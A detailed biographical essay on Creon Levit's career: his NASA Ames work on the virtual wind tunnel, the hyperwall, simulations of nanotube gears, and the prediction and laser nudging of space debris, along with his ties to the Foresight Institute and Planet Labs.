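# Creon Levit: his career at NASA Ames and Planet Labs, and his role at the Foresight Institute

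## Career outline and early work on scientific visualization

Creon Levit is a research scientist who spent more than thirty years at NASA's Ames Research Center, at Moffett Field in Silicon Valley. Since 2015 he has worked at Planet Labs, a San Francisco company that photographs the Earth every day from a large fleet of satellites. At NASA he worked on tools for visualizing simulated airflow, computer models of molecular machines, and a proposal to push space debris aside with laser light. He is also a senior research fellow of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to promote molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building programmable machines with atomic precision.

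Foresight Institute's *Creon Levit*, the fullest biography of him, lists him among the founders of the division that runs the supercomputers at NASA Ames. The division was first called Numerical Aerodynamic Simulation and is now NASA Advanced Supercomputing, both abbreviated NAS. Ames opened in 1939 as a wind-tunnel laboratory for propeller aircraft. Its engineers later took up computational fluid dynamics, which uses computers to solve the equations of motion for air and other fluids, and in 1985 the center broke ground on a building for the supercomputers this work required.

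Levit arrived at NASA Ames in the early 1980s, helped found the NAS division, and by 1991 was publishing on virtual reality for aerodynamics. He then co-founded the center's molecular nanotechnology group. From 1999 to 2001 he directed a private research body, the International Space Sciences Organization. By 2003 he was publishing from Ames again, and he later held senior posts there before leaving for Planet Labs in 2015. None of his published biographies mentions a university, field of study or degree, and "applied physics" on his Foresight profile refers to a field of work.

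### The International Space Sciences Organization

Levit spent his two years away from government work at the International Space Sciences Organization, where he had about 15 full-time employees whose job was to investigate and fund new technologies for space propulsion and energy production. Joe Firmage, a software entrepreneur who had co-founded the internet consultancy USWeb, set up the organization in October 1998, and its science operations began on 28 July 1999, according to SourceWatch's *Joseph Firmage*. Firmage had meanwhile become known in UFO circles through an online book, *The Truth*.

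The practical details come mostly from an appeal for members that Firmage wrote in August 2001, which appears in Planetwork's *Joe Firmage*. He described Levit's organization as the experimental group of a larger nonprofit, by then called Motion Sciences Organization. Bernard Haisch, formerly of Lockheed Martin, led the theoretical group, which worked from a 1994 paper in *Physical Review A*. In it, Haisch and his co-authors proposed that inertia, the resistance of matter to acceleration, comes from the electromagnetic field that quantum theory assigns to empty space. Firmage hoped that, if this was right, an engine might produce thrust without expelling propellant, and it might be possible to draw energy from the vacuum.

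These are very large hopes, because a rocket moves forward by expelling mass backward, and an engine that expels nothing has to transfer momentum to something else. Firmage reported that a few lines of inquiry had led to experiments and that early data justified more research, but he described no apparatus and gave no measurements. He credited Levit's team with "considerable caution", though he was appealing for members and could be expected to praise the team.

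No available source states whether Levit took leave from NASA for those years or resigned and later returned, and the totals in his biographies don't settle the question. The host of the Finding Genius Podcast introduced him as a man with 32 years at NASA Ames, while the episode's written summary gives 33. In August 2001, Firmage called him a 19-year veteran of the center. If those 19 years run up to the date of the appeal, Levit started in about 1982, and 1982 to 2015 makes 33 years only if the private interlude counts as NASA service. If they end in 1999, when he left for Firmage's organization, he started in about 1980, and the 19 years before the interlude plus the 14 after it also make 33.

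Other biographies avoid the problem by being vaguer. Weinstein and Heying, in *Creon Levit on the DarkHorse Podcast*, give "over 30 years", and The Long Now Foundation's *Creon Levit* gives "over three decades". The Galileo Project's *Creon Levit* dates only the move to Planet Labs, also to 2015. The agreement between these pages is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the biographies probably rest on Levit's own account. The career list in Lifeboat Foundation's *Existential Hope* matches Foresight's almost word for word, and hosts and institutes usually print what a speaker sends them. NASA's technical papers are better evidence, because colleagues wrote them at the time and divided up the credit.

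### The virtual wind tunnel

The earliest project that such papers document well is the virtual wind tunnel, which Levit led with Steve Bryson, a Computer Sciences Corporation researcher working at the NAS division. It addressed a problem created by the success of computational fluid dynamics. A simulation of the air around an aircraft yields millions of numbers for each instant. The features an engineer cares about, such as a vortex coming off a wing, are three-dimensional and keep moving, so they are hard to find and easy to misread on a flat screen.

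*The virtual wind tunnel* (Bryson and Levit, 1992) describes a virtual environment in which the user wears a head-tracked stereo display and a glove fitted with sensors. Bryson and Levit are also credited with a 90-second film, *NASA Ames Virtual Windtunnel*, in the video review of the computer graphics society SIGGRAPH. *The Virtual Windtunnel* (Bryson, 1993) gives the most detailed account of the working system.

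The system displayed airflow that a separate program had calculated and stored beforehand. The standard test case, a Harrier jump jet in hover, had 106 instants with values at 2,833,700 points each, for a total of 5.6 gigabytes. The user looked into a stereoscopic viewer mounted on a jointed boom. Sensors in the joints tracked the user's head, and the computer redrew the scene for that viewpoint. The developers preferred the boom to a helmet because the pictures in the liquid-crystal helmets of the day were too coarse.

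The glove measured the position of the hand and the bend of the fingers, and the software recognized only two gestures, a fist and a pointing finger. Pointing in empty space opened a menu. Making a fist near a "rake", a line of starting points for simulated particles, grabbed it. The user could then drag the rake through the flow while the computer recalculated the particles' paths from the new starting points. This was much like moving a smoke wand in a real wind tunnel, except that the hand did not disturb the air.

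Such a path can be computed with simple arithmetic. In a flat flow where air circles a central point, the velocity at position (x, y), in meters, might be (−y, x) meters per second. A particle is released at (1, 0), where the velocity is (0, 1), and advanced in time steps of half a second. The crudest method would use that starting velocity for the whole step. Bryson used a second-order Runge-Kutta method. The simplest method of this kind, the midpoint rule, first takes a trial half-step to find the velocity there. A quarter of a second at (0, 1) leads to (1, 0.25), where the velocity is (−0.25, 1). The particle then takes the full step from its starting point at this midpoint velocity, which brings it to (0.875, 0.5).

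The second step starts at (0.875, 0.5), where the velocity is (−0.5, 0.875). The trial half-step reaches (0.75, 0.719), where the velocity is (−0.719, 0.75), and the full step ends at (0.516, 0.875). The true path is a circle of radius 1 meter, and after two steps the particle is 1.016 meters from the center. The crude method would have put it at (0.75, 1), 1.25 meters from the center, and the user would have seen circling air appear to spiral outward. If the user drags the starting point to (2, 0), the computer discards the old path and computes a new one through (1.75, 1) and (1.031, 1.75).

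The real system did this in three dimensions for several thousand particles within a tenth of a second, and it chose the step size so that each particle took a set number of steps per grid cell. It could draw several kinds of line. A streamline follows the flow at a single instant, as in the example. A particle path follows one particle as the flow changes, so each step may need data from a later instant. A streakline joins particles released one after another from the same point, like smoke from a nozzle.

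The computer had to fetch the data, calculate the paths and draw them within a tenth of a second. Below about 8 to 10 frames a second, the illusion of being inside the scene breaks down, and delays of more than 0.1 seconds between moving the hand and seeing the result make people noticeably worse at placing things. The velocities alone took up 36 megabytes per instant of the Harrier flow, so playing it at ten instants a second meant reading 360 megabytes a second, more than any disk could supply. The data therefore had to be held in memory, and the main workstation had 256 megabytes, enough for 7 of the 106 instants at most. A Convex supercomputer with a gigabyte of memory, linked to the workstations by a fast network, could hold about 28.

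Memory grew over the following years, but the simulations grew faster. In *Visualizing Aircraft Aerodynamic Design*, Bryson (1997) reported that data sets in 1996 were as large as 300 gigabytes, with 60 megabytes per instant, and had to be read at 600 megabytes a second. The largest graphics workstations had 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for less than half a minute of a playback that would last more than eight minutes. NASA Ames had disks that reached 300 megabytes a second, half the required speed. Compression did not help much, because the methods that saved space distorted the flow too badly and the lossless ones sometimes made the files bigger. Bryson called the problem unsolved and expected it to get worse.

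Calculation time was easier to manage. Many researchers told the developers that they preferred a fast, rough answer while exploring and would check anything interesting later with a slower method. The software therefore gave each visualization a time budget and adjusted its accuracy to fit.

Bryson claimed that head movement and stereo vision let engineers perceive complicated structures in a flow more accurately and easily than conventional displays did. That is plausible, but it is a developer's judgment, and he reported no trial in which engineers found more vortices, or found them sooner, with the boom than with an ordinary screen. By 1993 the system had drawn enthusiasm at many demonstrations but was not in general use, and Bryson wrote that it would need many refinements to become a useful tool. By 1996 several NASA sites were evaluating it, and a general release was expected in early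 1997. Neither paper names an aircraft whose design changed because of the system.

In his acknowledgments, Bryson credits Levit and himself with the initial concept and prototype. He credits Michael Gerald-Yamasaki and himself with the version that ran across several computers, and four other colleagues with parts of the computational and interface code. This supports the biographies' description of Levit as co-leader.

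### The hyperwall

The virtual wind tunnel put one person inside one simulation, but by the early 2000s engineers at Ames were simulating the same vehicle at many speeds and angles and wanted to compare the results. The hyperwall, a seven-by-seven grid of 49 flat screens, was built for that purpose. *The Hyperwall*, by Sandstrom, Henze and Levit, gives its size as around 64 million pixels over some 55 square feet. Virginia Tech's bibliography *Related Work* lists the paper under a 2003 conference in London.

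Large walls of screens, usually called powerwalls, already existed, and they combined their screens into one huge picture. The hyperwall could do that too, but its main use was to show many different, related pictures side by side. Each screen had its own computer, with two processors and a graphics card. A program called hyperx copied a user's mouse movements and keystrokes from a master computer to whichever of the 49 machines the user had selected, so one mouse movement could rotate the aircraft on all the selected screens. Because the copied input had the same form as input from an ordinary user, much existing software ran on the wall unchanged.

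Each screen's position carried information, as a cell's position does in a spreadsheet. *Multiple-Flat-Panel System Displays Multidimensional Data* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2006) gives an example in which 16 screens show the airflow around a proposed reusable launch vehicle. The Mach number, which is speed as a multiple of the speed of sound, increases from left to right, and the angle at which the vehicle meets the air increases from bottom to top. All 16 pictures use the same viewpoint and the same color scale for pressure, so differences in color between neighboring screens show differences in pressure, and viewers find the patterns by eye.

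Sandstrom and colleagues also used it for problems with more dimensions than a single picture can show. Describing how two electrons share the space around a water molecule takes six coordinates, three for each electron. Each screen displayed three of them as a solid volume, and the other three depended on the screen's position on a plane that the user could tilt and slide. In another trial, they ran live simulations of dozens of carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, while the user applied an expanding force to all of them at once. The smaller tubes tended to break apart.

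The wall had no general way to subtract the result on one screen from the result on the next, so users could miss differences too small to see. If one machine drew a demanding scene at 3 frames a second while its neighbors ran at 15, their views also drifted apart until the user let go of the mouse and the slow machine caught up. Synchronized animation generally required changes to the software.

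Levit was the third of three authors on the paper and one of seven people NASA Tech Briefs credits with the work. His biographies call him a "co-principal investigator", which fits a team effort. The hyperwall seems to have become more established in routine use than the virtual wind tunnel had. NASA's *Visualization Resources*, a NAS division page archived in 2009, still listed it as available to researchers, with Chris Henze as the contact, and Ames later built a successor, hyperwall-2, with 256 million pixels.

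### The Columbia investigation

Levit's biographies also list him as an investigator on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. The board had 13 members and about 120 investigators, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Synopsis*, and the biographies describe Levit as an investigator rather than a member.

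NASA's *Debris Transport Analysis* (2003), a primary document appended to the board's report, establishes that his division took part, thanking the NAS division for "outstanding support". The analysis used computational fluid dynamics to work out how a piece of insulating foam broke from the external tank and hit the left wing about 82 seconds into the flight. It included more than 240 simulations of tumbling foam of different sizes and densities, and found that density had the greatest effect on impact speed. The simulated impact speed for a typical piece was between 750 and 1,000 feet per second. The biographies are the only evidence that Levit himself took part in the investigation, and they don't describe the work he did.

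## Simulations and designs for molecular machines at NASA Ames

Between his work on the virtual wind tunnel and the hyperwall, Levit helped start a small group in the NAS division that designed machines out of single molecules, an odd subject for an organization that ran supercomputers for aircraft engineers. *Computational Molecular Nanotechnology at NASA Ames Research Center, 1996* (Globus, Bailey and colleagues, 1996) explains why the division took it up. The lead author was Al Globus, a computer scientist who worked at Ames for the contractor MRJ, and Levit was listed last of the five authors.

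Their case began with the cost of reaching orbit, then about $10,000 a pound. Molecular nanotechnology, if it worked, might yield a diamond-like material far stronger for its weight than metal. Tom McKendree, an engineer at Hughes, had replaced the titanium in existing designs for single-stage rockets with this hypothetical material, changing nothing else. The payload rose from 1–5% of the launch weight to 9–12%. The authors also expected computer chips to need atomic precision early in the 21st century, and spacecraft to shrink along with their components.

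The division also hoped that in-house research would help it prepare the right supercomputers, because simulating complex molecular machines would take enormous computing power. NASA had made Ames its lead center for information technology, so the group did only computational work. The group acknowledged that this work alone would not deliver the benefits and that a partner center would have to do the experiments.

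In 1996 the group had four full-time people (one civil servant and three contractors), eight workstations, time on the division's parallel supercomputers and $600,000 in research grants for the coming fiscal year. One project used FAST, a NAS visualization program, to show the distribution of electrons in a molecule. The project's web link leads to a folder named "Creon", so the project was probably Levit's.

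The group's goals were very ambitious for its size. Within five to seven years, it wanted a computer-tested design for a replicator, a machine that could copy itself and also make something useful, such as a long fiber as strong as diamond. It wanted software for designing molecular factories within ten to fifteen years, and an efficient factory design that chemists could make within fifteen to twenty-five. The group thought it probably could not meet these goals without more resources. The last deadline passed in 2021 without such a design.

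Foresight Institute calls the group the first federally funded research lab devoted to molecular nanotechnology. The project was about a year old in 1996, so it began around 1995. That year, Tuzun, Noid and Sumpter, who worked at Oak Ridge, another federally funded laboratory, published simulations of graphite shafts turning inside graphite cylinders in *The dynamics of molecular bearings* (1995). Federal money was therefore already paying for simulations of this kind of machine part. Foresight's claim may still be right, because nothing suggests that Oak Ridge had a group devoted to the subject, though "lab" overstates the size of a four-person group. The larger Ames Center for Nanotechnology dates from 1997 and had about 50 full-time researchers by 2005, according to NASA.

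### From diamond to carbon tubes

The group started from the work of K. Eric Drexler, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler analyzed machines made of diamond-like parts. Other molecular machines would build them by mechanosynthesis, pressing reactive molecules against a chosen spot so that a bond forms only there. Diamond is attractive for this because strong bonds hold every atom in a rigid three-dimensional lattice.

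In *NanoDesign*, Globus and Jaffe wrote that no one knew how to build such parts in a laboratory. They proposed fullerenes instead, which are closed cages and tubes of carbon. The best known is C60, a ball of sixty atoms. The tubes, called carbon nanotubes, are in effect rolled-up sheets of graphite one atom thick. In principle, balls and tubes could serve as the points and lines of a three-dimensional structure.

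Globus and Jaffe had practical reasons to think these materials were easier to obtain. In September 1996, Globus had received an email advertisement offering fullerenes by the gram. Another laboratory had reported turning 70% of its carbon into nanotubes, and chemists already knew many ways to attach other molecules to C60. But the high-yield process made a different kind of nanotube from the one in most of the group's simulations.

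### The nanotube gears

Jie Han, Globus, Richard Jaffe and Glenn Deardorff presented the group's best-known design, a pair of meshing gears, in a 1997 paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Levit was not an author of that paper, but he co-wrote a review that describes the work. *Machine phase fullerene nanotechnology* (Globus, Bauschlicher and colleagues, 1998) explains how the gears were supposed to function.

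Each gear was about two nanometers across and consisted of a nanotube with a row of teeth around it. The teeth were benzyne molecules, which are benzene rings missing two neighboring hydrogen atoms, so they bond quickly at that edge. Chemists had shown that benzyne attaches to C60 under mild conditions, and quantum calculations by Jaffe and Han indicated that it would also stay attached to a nanotube. In a sample file in *NanoDesign*, each tube has 616 atoms and its teeth have 70, enough for seven teeth of ten atoms each, so the pair of gears has 1,372 atoms.

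Han and his co-authors simulated the turning tubes with molecular dynamics, in which the computer calculates the force on every atom from the positions of its neighbors, moves all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. The forces were calculated with Brenner's potential, a formula that is fitted to the known behavior of diamond, graphite and small hydrocarbon molecules and allows bonds to break and form. Simulated springs, instead of bearings, held the ends of the tubes. The simulation had no motor, so the program pushed the end atoms of one tube slightly around the axis at every step.

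At 100 billion turns a second, one turn takes ten trillionths of a second. With a time step of half a femtosecond, a common choice for molecules that contain hydrogen, the computer has to recalculate all the forces 20,000 times to simulate one turn. The tips of the teeth would move at about 630 meters a second, nearly twice the speed of sound in air.

The second gear followed the first at speeds up to about 100 billion turns a second. Above that, the teeth slipped past each other, but no bonds broke, and the gears meshed again when the motor slowed. Scientific American's *A Turn of the Gear* reported that they would "rotate best" at about 100 billion turns a second. The review gives a working range of 50 to 100 billion, so the magazine's figure is closer to the maximum than to the ideal speed.

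With gears of unequal size, the small gear turned properly when the motor drove the large one. When the motor drove the small gear instead, the motion became very complicated and the large gear hardly rotated, perhaps because it was too heavy to start turning. A toothed shaft and a gear converted rotation into straight-line motion, and vice versa.

The gears would also stop working well somewhere between 600 and 1,000 kelvin, according to NASA Tech Briefs' *Gears Based on Carbon Nanotubes* (2005), although their bonds should survive to at least 3,000 kelvin. They again usually failed by slipping, which happened when the teeth tilted. The gears worked as long as their rotational energy was less than the energy needed to tilt a tooth by 20 degrees.

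In most of these runs a "software thermostat" held the gears at a chosen temperature. Han, Globus and Jaffe (1997), in *The Molecular Dynamics of Carbon Nanotube Gears in He and Ne Atomspheres*, replaced it with cold helium or neon. With the gas at 200 kelvin and less than half an atmosphere, the gears warmed to about 400 kelvin and then cooled almost to the temperature of the gas. The gas also halved their speed, and at higher pressures the teeth slipped. According to the review, the gears did not turn in the gas until the programmers switched to a motor that could not stall, because it moved the end atoms by a fixed amount whatever forces opposed it. The cooling was achieved only with this motor.

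Deepak Srivastava, another member of the group, tried a less artificial motor. He placed a positive and a negative charge on opposite sides of a tube and applied an electric field that alternated 140 billion times a second. The gears kept turning in one direction, but he could not predict which. The papers call the source of the field a laser, though at that frequency it would emit millimeter waves, not light.

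All these results depend on the model. They indicate how such gears would move if they existed, "assuming you believe the force field", as Globus and Jaffe wrote, but not how to make them. In the review, Globus and colleagues acknowledged that problem. A chemist would have to place every tooth at an exact position, but the reaction does not favor one site over another, and the wall of a nanotube is nearly as unreactive as graphite. They suggested bending the tube until it buckled, since atoms at the kink should react more readily, but they had not tested this prediction in a laboratory.

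### The 1998 papers and the matter compiler

The review was mainly about larger ambitions. It used the term "machine phase" for a material made largely of microscopic machines, which could sense its surroundings, change shape and repair itself somewhat as skin does. Levit and his co-authors listed what such a technology would need, from power and cooling to control, and claimed some experimental or simulated basis for everything except two major parts, the overall system design and the manufacturing. Their idea for the system design, which they called "extremely preliminary", was a swarm of ball-like nodes and extendable rods that would grip one another, assemble more nodes and rods from supplied parts, and eventually split in two.

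They also described a memory in which a hydrogen atom on the surface of a diamond represents 0 and a fluorine atom represents 1. Charles Bauschlicher and his colleagues had calculated that a suitable molecule on the tip of a microscope probe could detect the difference. The paper gives the capacity as 10¹⁵ bytes per square centimeter, which looks about four times too high. The surface has about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ atoms per square centimeter, which at one bit per atom would store a little over 2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. This would still be about two million times the density the paper gives for a DVD.

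*NASA applications of molecular nanotechnology* (Globus, Bailey and colleagues, 1998) describes what the technology might do for each of NASA's missions. Levit was the fifth of seven authors. The most important numbers again came from McKendree, who estimated that rockets made of diamond-like material could reach low orbit for $153 to $412 per kilogram, against $16,000 to $59,000 for titanium ones. The paper calls the absolute costs "suspect", with good reason, because the model used a flat cost of $1,000 per kilogram of vehicle. The units are also inconsistent, since the group's other 1998 paper gives nearly the same range per pound.

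The space elevator was a bolder proposal, a cable running from the ground to far beyond geosynchronous orbit, the height at which a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Tension is greatest at that height, so the cable has to be thickest there. A diamond cable would need about 22 times the radius it had on the ground, and a steel one more than 10,000 times. The authors thought nanotubes might do better than diamond because a bundle of them should resist cracking. They did not claim to know how to make a cable 70,000 kilometers long or how to keep a broken one from falling on people.

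The paper underestimated the work needed to shield an orbiting colony of 10,000 people from radiation. It proposed fetching small asteroids, each with enough mass to cover 11 square meters, and estimated at least 90,000 trips. That figure is the colony's length times its diameter, divided by 11. The area of a cylinder's curved wall is π times its length times its diameter, so the true number would be well over a quarter of a million. The mistake hardly affects the paper's argument that only self-copying machines could do a job on this scale.

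They suggested making spare parts on a space station with a "matter compiler", a machine that turns raw material into many different products under software control. Levit had already explained this idea to the press in 1997, when the NASA news release *NASA Explains How Molecular-Sized Gears Might Work* publicized the gears. The Independent reported that the operator would supply something like natural gas, a program would specify an arrangement of atoms, and the machine would assemble them into parts large enough to see and handle.

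He told Scientific American that this was "not just science fiction", because biotechnology companies already had machines that took a sequence of amino acids and produced the corresponding peptide, a short protein-like chain. "But you can't make rockets out of peptides," he added. A peptide synthesizer does make molecules to order, but it adds each unit to the end of a chain by much the same reaction every time. A matter compiler would have to form different bonds at chosen points throughout a solid object, and do it fast enough to make something of useful size.

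Levit and his co-authors called the question of how to gain such control over matter "a major, unresolved issue". They wrote that nobody knew when it would happen, but that it would take decades and that the timing depended heavily on how much effort people put in.

### The 1997 Feynman Prize

In July 1997, the Foresight Institute invited entries for two $5,000 prizes, one for theory and one for experiment (Tschorn, 1997, *$5K Feynman Prizes in Nanotechnology*). The prizes were for researchers whose recent work had done the most to advance molecular nanotechnology, and Foresight planned to present them at its conference in Palo Alto that November. The theory prize went to a team of eleven from NASA Ames and MRJ, and the Foresight Institute lists Levit as a member.

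Judging by the other ten winners, the prize appears to have been for the team's computational work as a whole, not just the gears. Han, Globus, Jaffe and Deardorff wrote the gear paper. Bauschlicher, Alessandra Ricca, Marzio Rosi and H. Thuemmel worked on the diamond memory, and Srivastava and Stephen Barnard simulated nanotubes under compression. Levit is the only winner without a research paper on any of these topics. He was probably included for helping to found and run the group, and perhaps for visualization. The prize is an early documented link between him and Foresight.

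### The case against assemblers, and what chemists have built

Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, gave the keynote at the Palo Alto conference. Foresight Institute's *Talks and Posters* lists his subject as "Fullerene Pieces of a Future Nanotechnology". Smalley had also co-written the paper on the first experiment to put a nanotube on the tip of a probe microscope, which both 1998 papers relied on. Four years after the conference, he became the best-known critic of Drexler's assembler, a programmable machine that would build things by placing atoms or molecules one after another.

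Smalley objected that several neighboring atoms take part when a bond forms, so a machine would need to hold all of them at once to fully control the reaction. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms too and would not fit into the space. He also argued that an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for every atom. A tool would bring one reactive molecule to the right place, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. Living cells already work this way, since a ribosome reads a genetic sequence and joins amino acids in that order. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* calls biology an "existence proof" for the same reason. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce most of the materials engineers want.

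Drexler's reply refutes the strongest version of the objection, that no programmable machine can build molecules, but it gives much less support to the idea of diamond rockets or nanotube gears. Levit and his co-authors had noticed this gap in 1998, when they wrote that biological systems, unlike most aerospace hardware, usually work in solution at mild temperatures and pressures.

Experimenters have since made some of the simpler parts. In 1998, James Gimzewski, Reto Schlittler and Christian Joachim, who had won the experimental prize the year before, described a single molecule rotating inside a bearing of other molecules. The Kavli Foundation's *Materials Scientist Alex Zettl Wins Feynman Prize* describes the bearings that Zettl, of Berkeley, made from real carbon nanotubes. *Researcher Honored for Experimental Work in Nanotechnology* (Callier, 2010) reports that Óscar Custance and his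 colleagues in Japan identified single atoms on a surface and moved them into position at room temperature. Ben Feringa, a chemist known for light-driven molecular motors, received a Feynman Prize in 2025.

Toothed nanotube gears remain a subject for simulation. Che, Ng and Yeak (2015) studied them again with Brenner's formula in *Molecular dynamics modeling and simulations of carbon nanotube-based gears*. Since 1996, Foresight has offered a $250,000 Grand Prize for both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* still lists it as unclaimed.

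## Space debris and the proposal to move it with laser light

In his last years at NASA, Levit worked on space debris, which includes dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments from explosions and collisions. His biographies also list two senior posts at NASA Ames from this period, special assistant to the center director and chief scientist for the programs and projects directorate. The evidence for both titles is the biographies, since the debris papers give only Ames as his affiliation.

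A working satellite with fuel can avoid an approaching object, but two pieces of debris cannot steer away from each other. They usually meet at several kilometers a second, so a collision can break them into thousands of fragments that may hit something else. In 1978, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais predicted that collisions might eventually create debris faster than air drag removed it. Engineers now call this chain reaction the Kessler syndrome. Later modeling by J.-C. Liou and Nicholas Johnson of NASA indicated that debris would keep accumulating in the most crowded orbits even if launches stopped. The destruction of China's Fengyun-1C satellite in 2007 and the collision of the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 in 2009 together doubled the number of known fragments in orbit.

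Most proposed remedies involve sending spacecraft to remove about five of the largest objects every year, at an estimated $140 million to $500 million each. Levit and his colleagues proposed leaving the debris in orbit and preventing it from colliding. This required knowing days in advance which objects would pass dangerously close to each other, and having a cheap way to move one of them.

### Predicting orbits from public data

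The prediction work was part of a Space Traffic Management project at NASA Ames. James Mason, then a master's student at the International Space University, wrote software that compared predicted orbits with measured ones. In *Development of a MATLAB/STK TLE Accuracy Assessment Tool* (2009), he names Levit as his mentor during an internship at Ames.

The predictions came from two-line elements, the format in which the US military publishes the orbits of the objects it tracks. Two rows of figures describe the size, shape and tilt of an orbit, the object's place on it at a stated moment, and the effect of air drag. A standard program, SGP4, converts them into future positions. Its simplified formulas make it fast, but its errors grow quickly. A satellite operator who relies on it gets a long list of possible collisions, each too unlikely to justify using fuel.

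In *Improved orbit predictions using two-line elements* (2010), Levit and William Marshall set out to get better predictions from the same public data. Marshall, who later co-founded Planet Labs, was also working at Ames at the time. They reasoned that a series of two-line elements contains more information about an orbit than the latest set alone.

They usually took ten days of elements for an object and used SGP4 to calculate about 100 positions within that period. They treated these positions as observations. A slower, more detailed program then computed a trial orbit, accounting for the Earth's uneven gravity, the pull of the Moon and Sun, air drag and the pressure of sunlight. The software adjusted the trial orbit's starting position and velocity to minimize the sum of the squared distances between the orbit and the calculated positions. The detailed program then continued the fitted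 orbit for another 30 days.

Levit and Marshall tested the method on four satellites, Stella, Starlette, Ajisai and Etalon-2. Ground stations measure the positions of these satellites to about ten centimeters by bouncing laser pulses off them. Levit and Marshall made 50 predictions for each satellite, with different starting dates. The error typically grew by 1,500 meters a day with SGP4 and by about 100 meters a day with the new method, reaching about 3 kilometers after a month. The improvement after 30 days ranged from threefold for Etalon-2, which orbits at about 19,000 kilometers, to fiftyfold for Starlette, which orbits at about 800 kilometers. The two-line elements were already wrong by about 800 meters, and the fitting could not remove that error, so the new method was better only for predictions more than about a day ahead.

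These satellites are much easier to predict than debris. Stella weighs 48 kilograms but is only 24 centimeters across, so it has a cross-section of about 0.001 square meters per kilogram. In a sample of 100 debris objects that the group studied later, the median was 0.11, more than 100 times as much. Drag slows such objects far more, and nobody can forecast the density of the upper atmosphere exactly. Levit and Marshall acknowledged that their method would also have to estimate each debris object's ratio of area to mass, and they were still running experiments on this when they wrote the paper.

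They had better evidence that computers could handle the number of objects. Chris Henze, who had worked with Levit on the hyperwall, checked every object in the public catalog against every other for a week ahead. This took about a minute on about 200 processor cores of the Pleiades supercomputer at Ames, and a simulated future catalog of 2.5 million objects took about 40 minutes.

### The 2011 proposal

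The 2010 paper ended by suggesting a use for such predictions. If the error grows by only 100 meters a day, a very small push several days before a predicted collision may be enough to prevent it, and laser light from the ground could supply that push. Levit and Marshall wrote that this might provide "a permanent solution" to the growth of debris, though they had tested the idea on only one simulated object.

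In *Orbital Debris-Debris Collision Avoidance* (2011), Mason, Jan Stupl of Stanford University, Marshall and Levit worked out the idea in detail. They proposed aiming a 5-kilowatt industrial laser through a 1.5-meter telescope that could turn fast enough to follow debris across the sky. Earlier proposals had used lasers to vaporize some of an object's surface so that the escaping material would push it out of orbit, which requires changing its speed by 100 meters a second or more. Avoiding a collision requires a change of a centimeter a second or less, which can come from photon pressure, the small push that light exerts on any surface it strikes.

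For an object that absorbs all the light, the acceleration is:

acceleration = intensity × area ÷ (mass × speed of light)

Suppose the light on the object is about five times as strong as sunlight, or 7,000 watts per square meter, and the object has 0.1 square meters of area per kilogram. The acceleration is 7,000 × 0.1 ÷ 300,000,000 (the speed of light in meters per second), or about 2.3 millionths of a meter per second squared. A 100-second pass changes the object's speed by about 0.23 millimeters per second.

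At that speed, an object moving in a straight line would drift only 20 meters in a day. In orbit the shift is three times as large, because a change in speed also changes how long the object takes to circle the Earth. If the laser slows an object 700 kilometers up, the object drops into an orbit about 44 centimeters lower on average. The lower orbit is shorter and faster, so the object completes it about half a millisecond sooner. It travels 7.5 kilometers a second, so after one orbit it is about 4 meters ahead of where it would have been. After a day, or between 14 and 15 orbits, it is about 60 meters ahead. The shift keeps growing without another push, which is why warning time matters so much.

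This calculation assumes that the whole push lies along the orbit, which a laser on the ground cannot achieve. As the object approaches, the light pushes it backward and upward. When the object is overhead, the light pushes it only upward. After that, the light pushes it forward, which undoes the earlier braking. Mason and colleagues therefore had the laser fire only during the first half of each pass.

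The beam pushes most directly along an object's orbit when the object is low in the sky, but the beam is also weakest there. When an object at an altitude of 700 kilometers is 10 degrees above the horizon, almost 90% of the push lies along its orbit, but the object is about 2,150 kilometers from the telescope. Even a perfect beam spreads with distance. Without air in the way, the 5-kilowatt beam would be about 1.4 meters across at 1,000 kilometers and deliver roughly 6,400 watts per square meter at its center. At 2,150 kilometers it would deliver about a fifth of that, and near the horizon it must also cross much more air.

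The paper's first detailed case was a 5-kilogram lens cap from the Japanese space telescope Akari, with an estimated 0.04 square meters of area per kilogram. In the simulation, a laser in Antarctica fired at it on 25 passes in 48 hours and made it drift by 162 meters a day. That is about 6.5 meters a day for each pass, compared with 24 for the same object in the idealized 100-second pass. The error in the lens cap's predicted position grew by 178 meters a day, so the laser's effect was about as large as the uncertainty. Mason and colleagues concluded that the laser might still reduce the risk of a collision, and that better orbit data would help.

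They then simulated 100 debris objects in crowded near-polar orbits between 600 and 1,100 kilometers up. They counted a drift of more than 200 meters a day as significant because it would exceed the growth in error of a good orbit prediction. After two days of passes over a laser station in Antarctica, 51 of the objects exceeded this threshold. Only 5 did with the same laser in Hawaii or Australia, and 11 with it in Alaska, because objects in these orbits pass over the polar regions much more often. Antarctica is also one of the hardest places on Earth to build and run a laser station. A preprint of the paper gives 62 objects for a 10-kilowatt laser in Antarctica, while the group's 2012 paper, citing the published version, gives 56.

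Mason and colleagues estimated that such a station could prevent up to 39% of collisions involving the large objects most likely to produce new debris. They multiplied the share of close approaches that involve debris (75%) by the share of their sample that the laser could move. The estimate assumes that any object drifting by 200 meters a day would avoid a collision. They did not calculate the probability of any collision, and said that a full analysis would need to.

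The plan also depended on aiming the light precisely. Without correction, air turbulence would make the system about ten times less effective. The simulation assumed a flexible mirror that canceled much of the distortion, and based the mirror's performance on 1998 experiments for an American missile-defense laser. The authors knew of no existing system that could do this while tracking an object in low orbit. Their chosen telescope could point to within about a tenth of an arcsecond, which is half a meter at a distance of 1,000 kilometers, and they conceded that this might not be accurate enough for small debris. They proposed to keep correcting the aim from the target's own image, and noted that a station at Mount Stromlo in Australia could already follow 5-centimeter debris with a much weaker laser.

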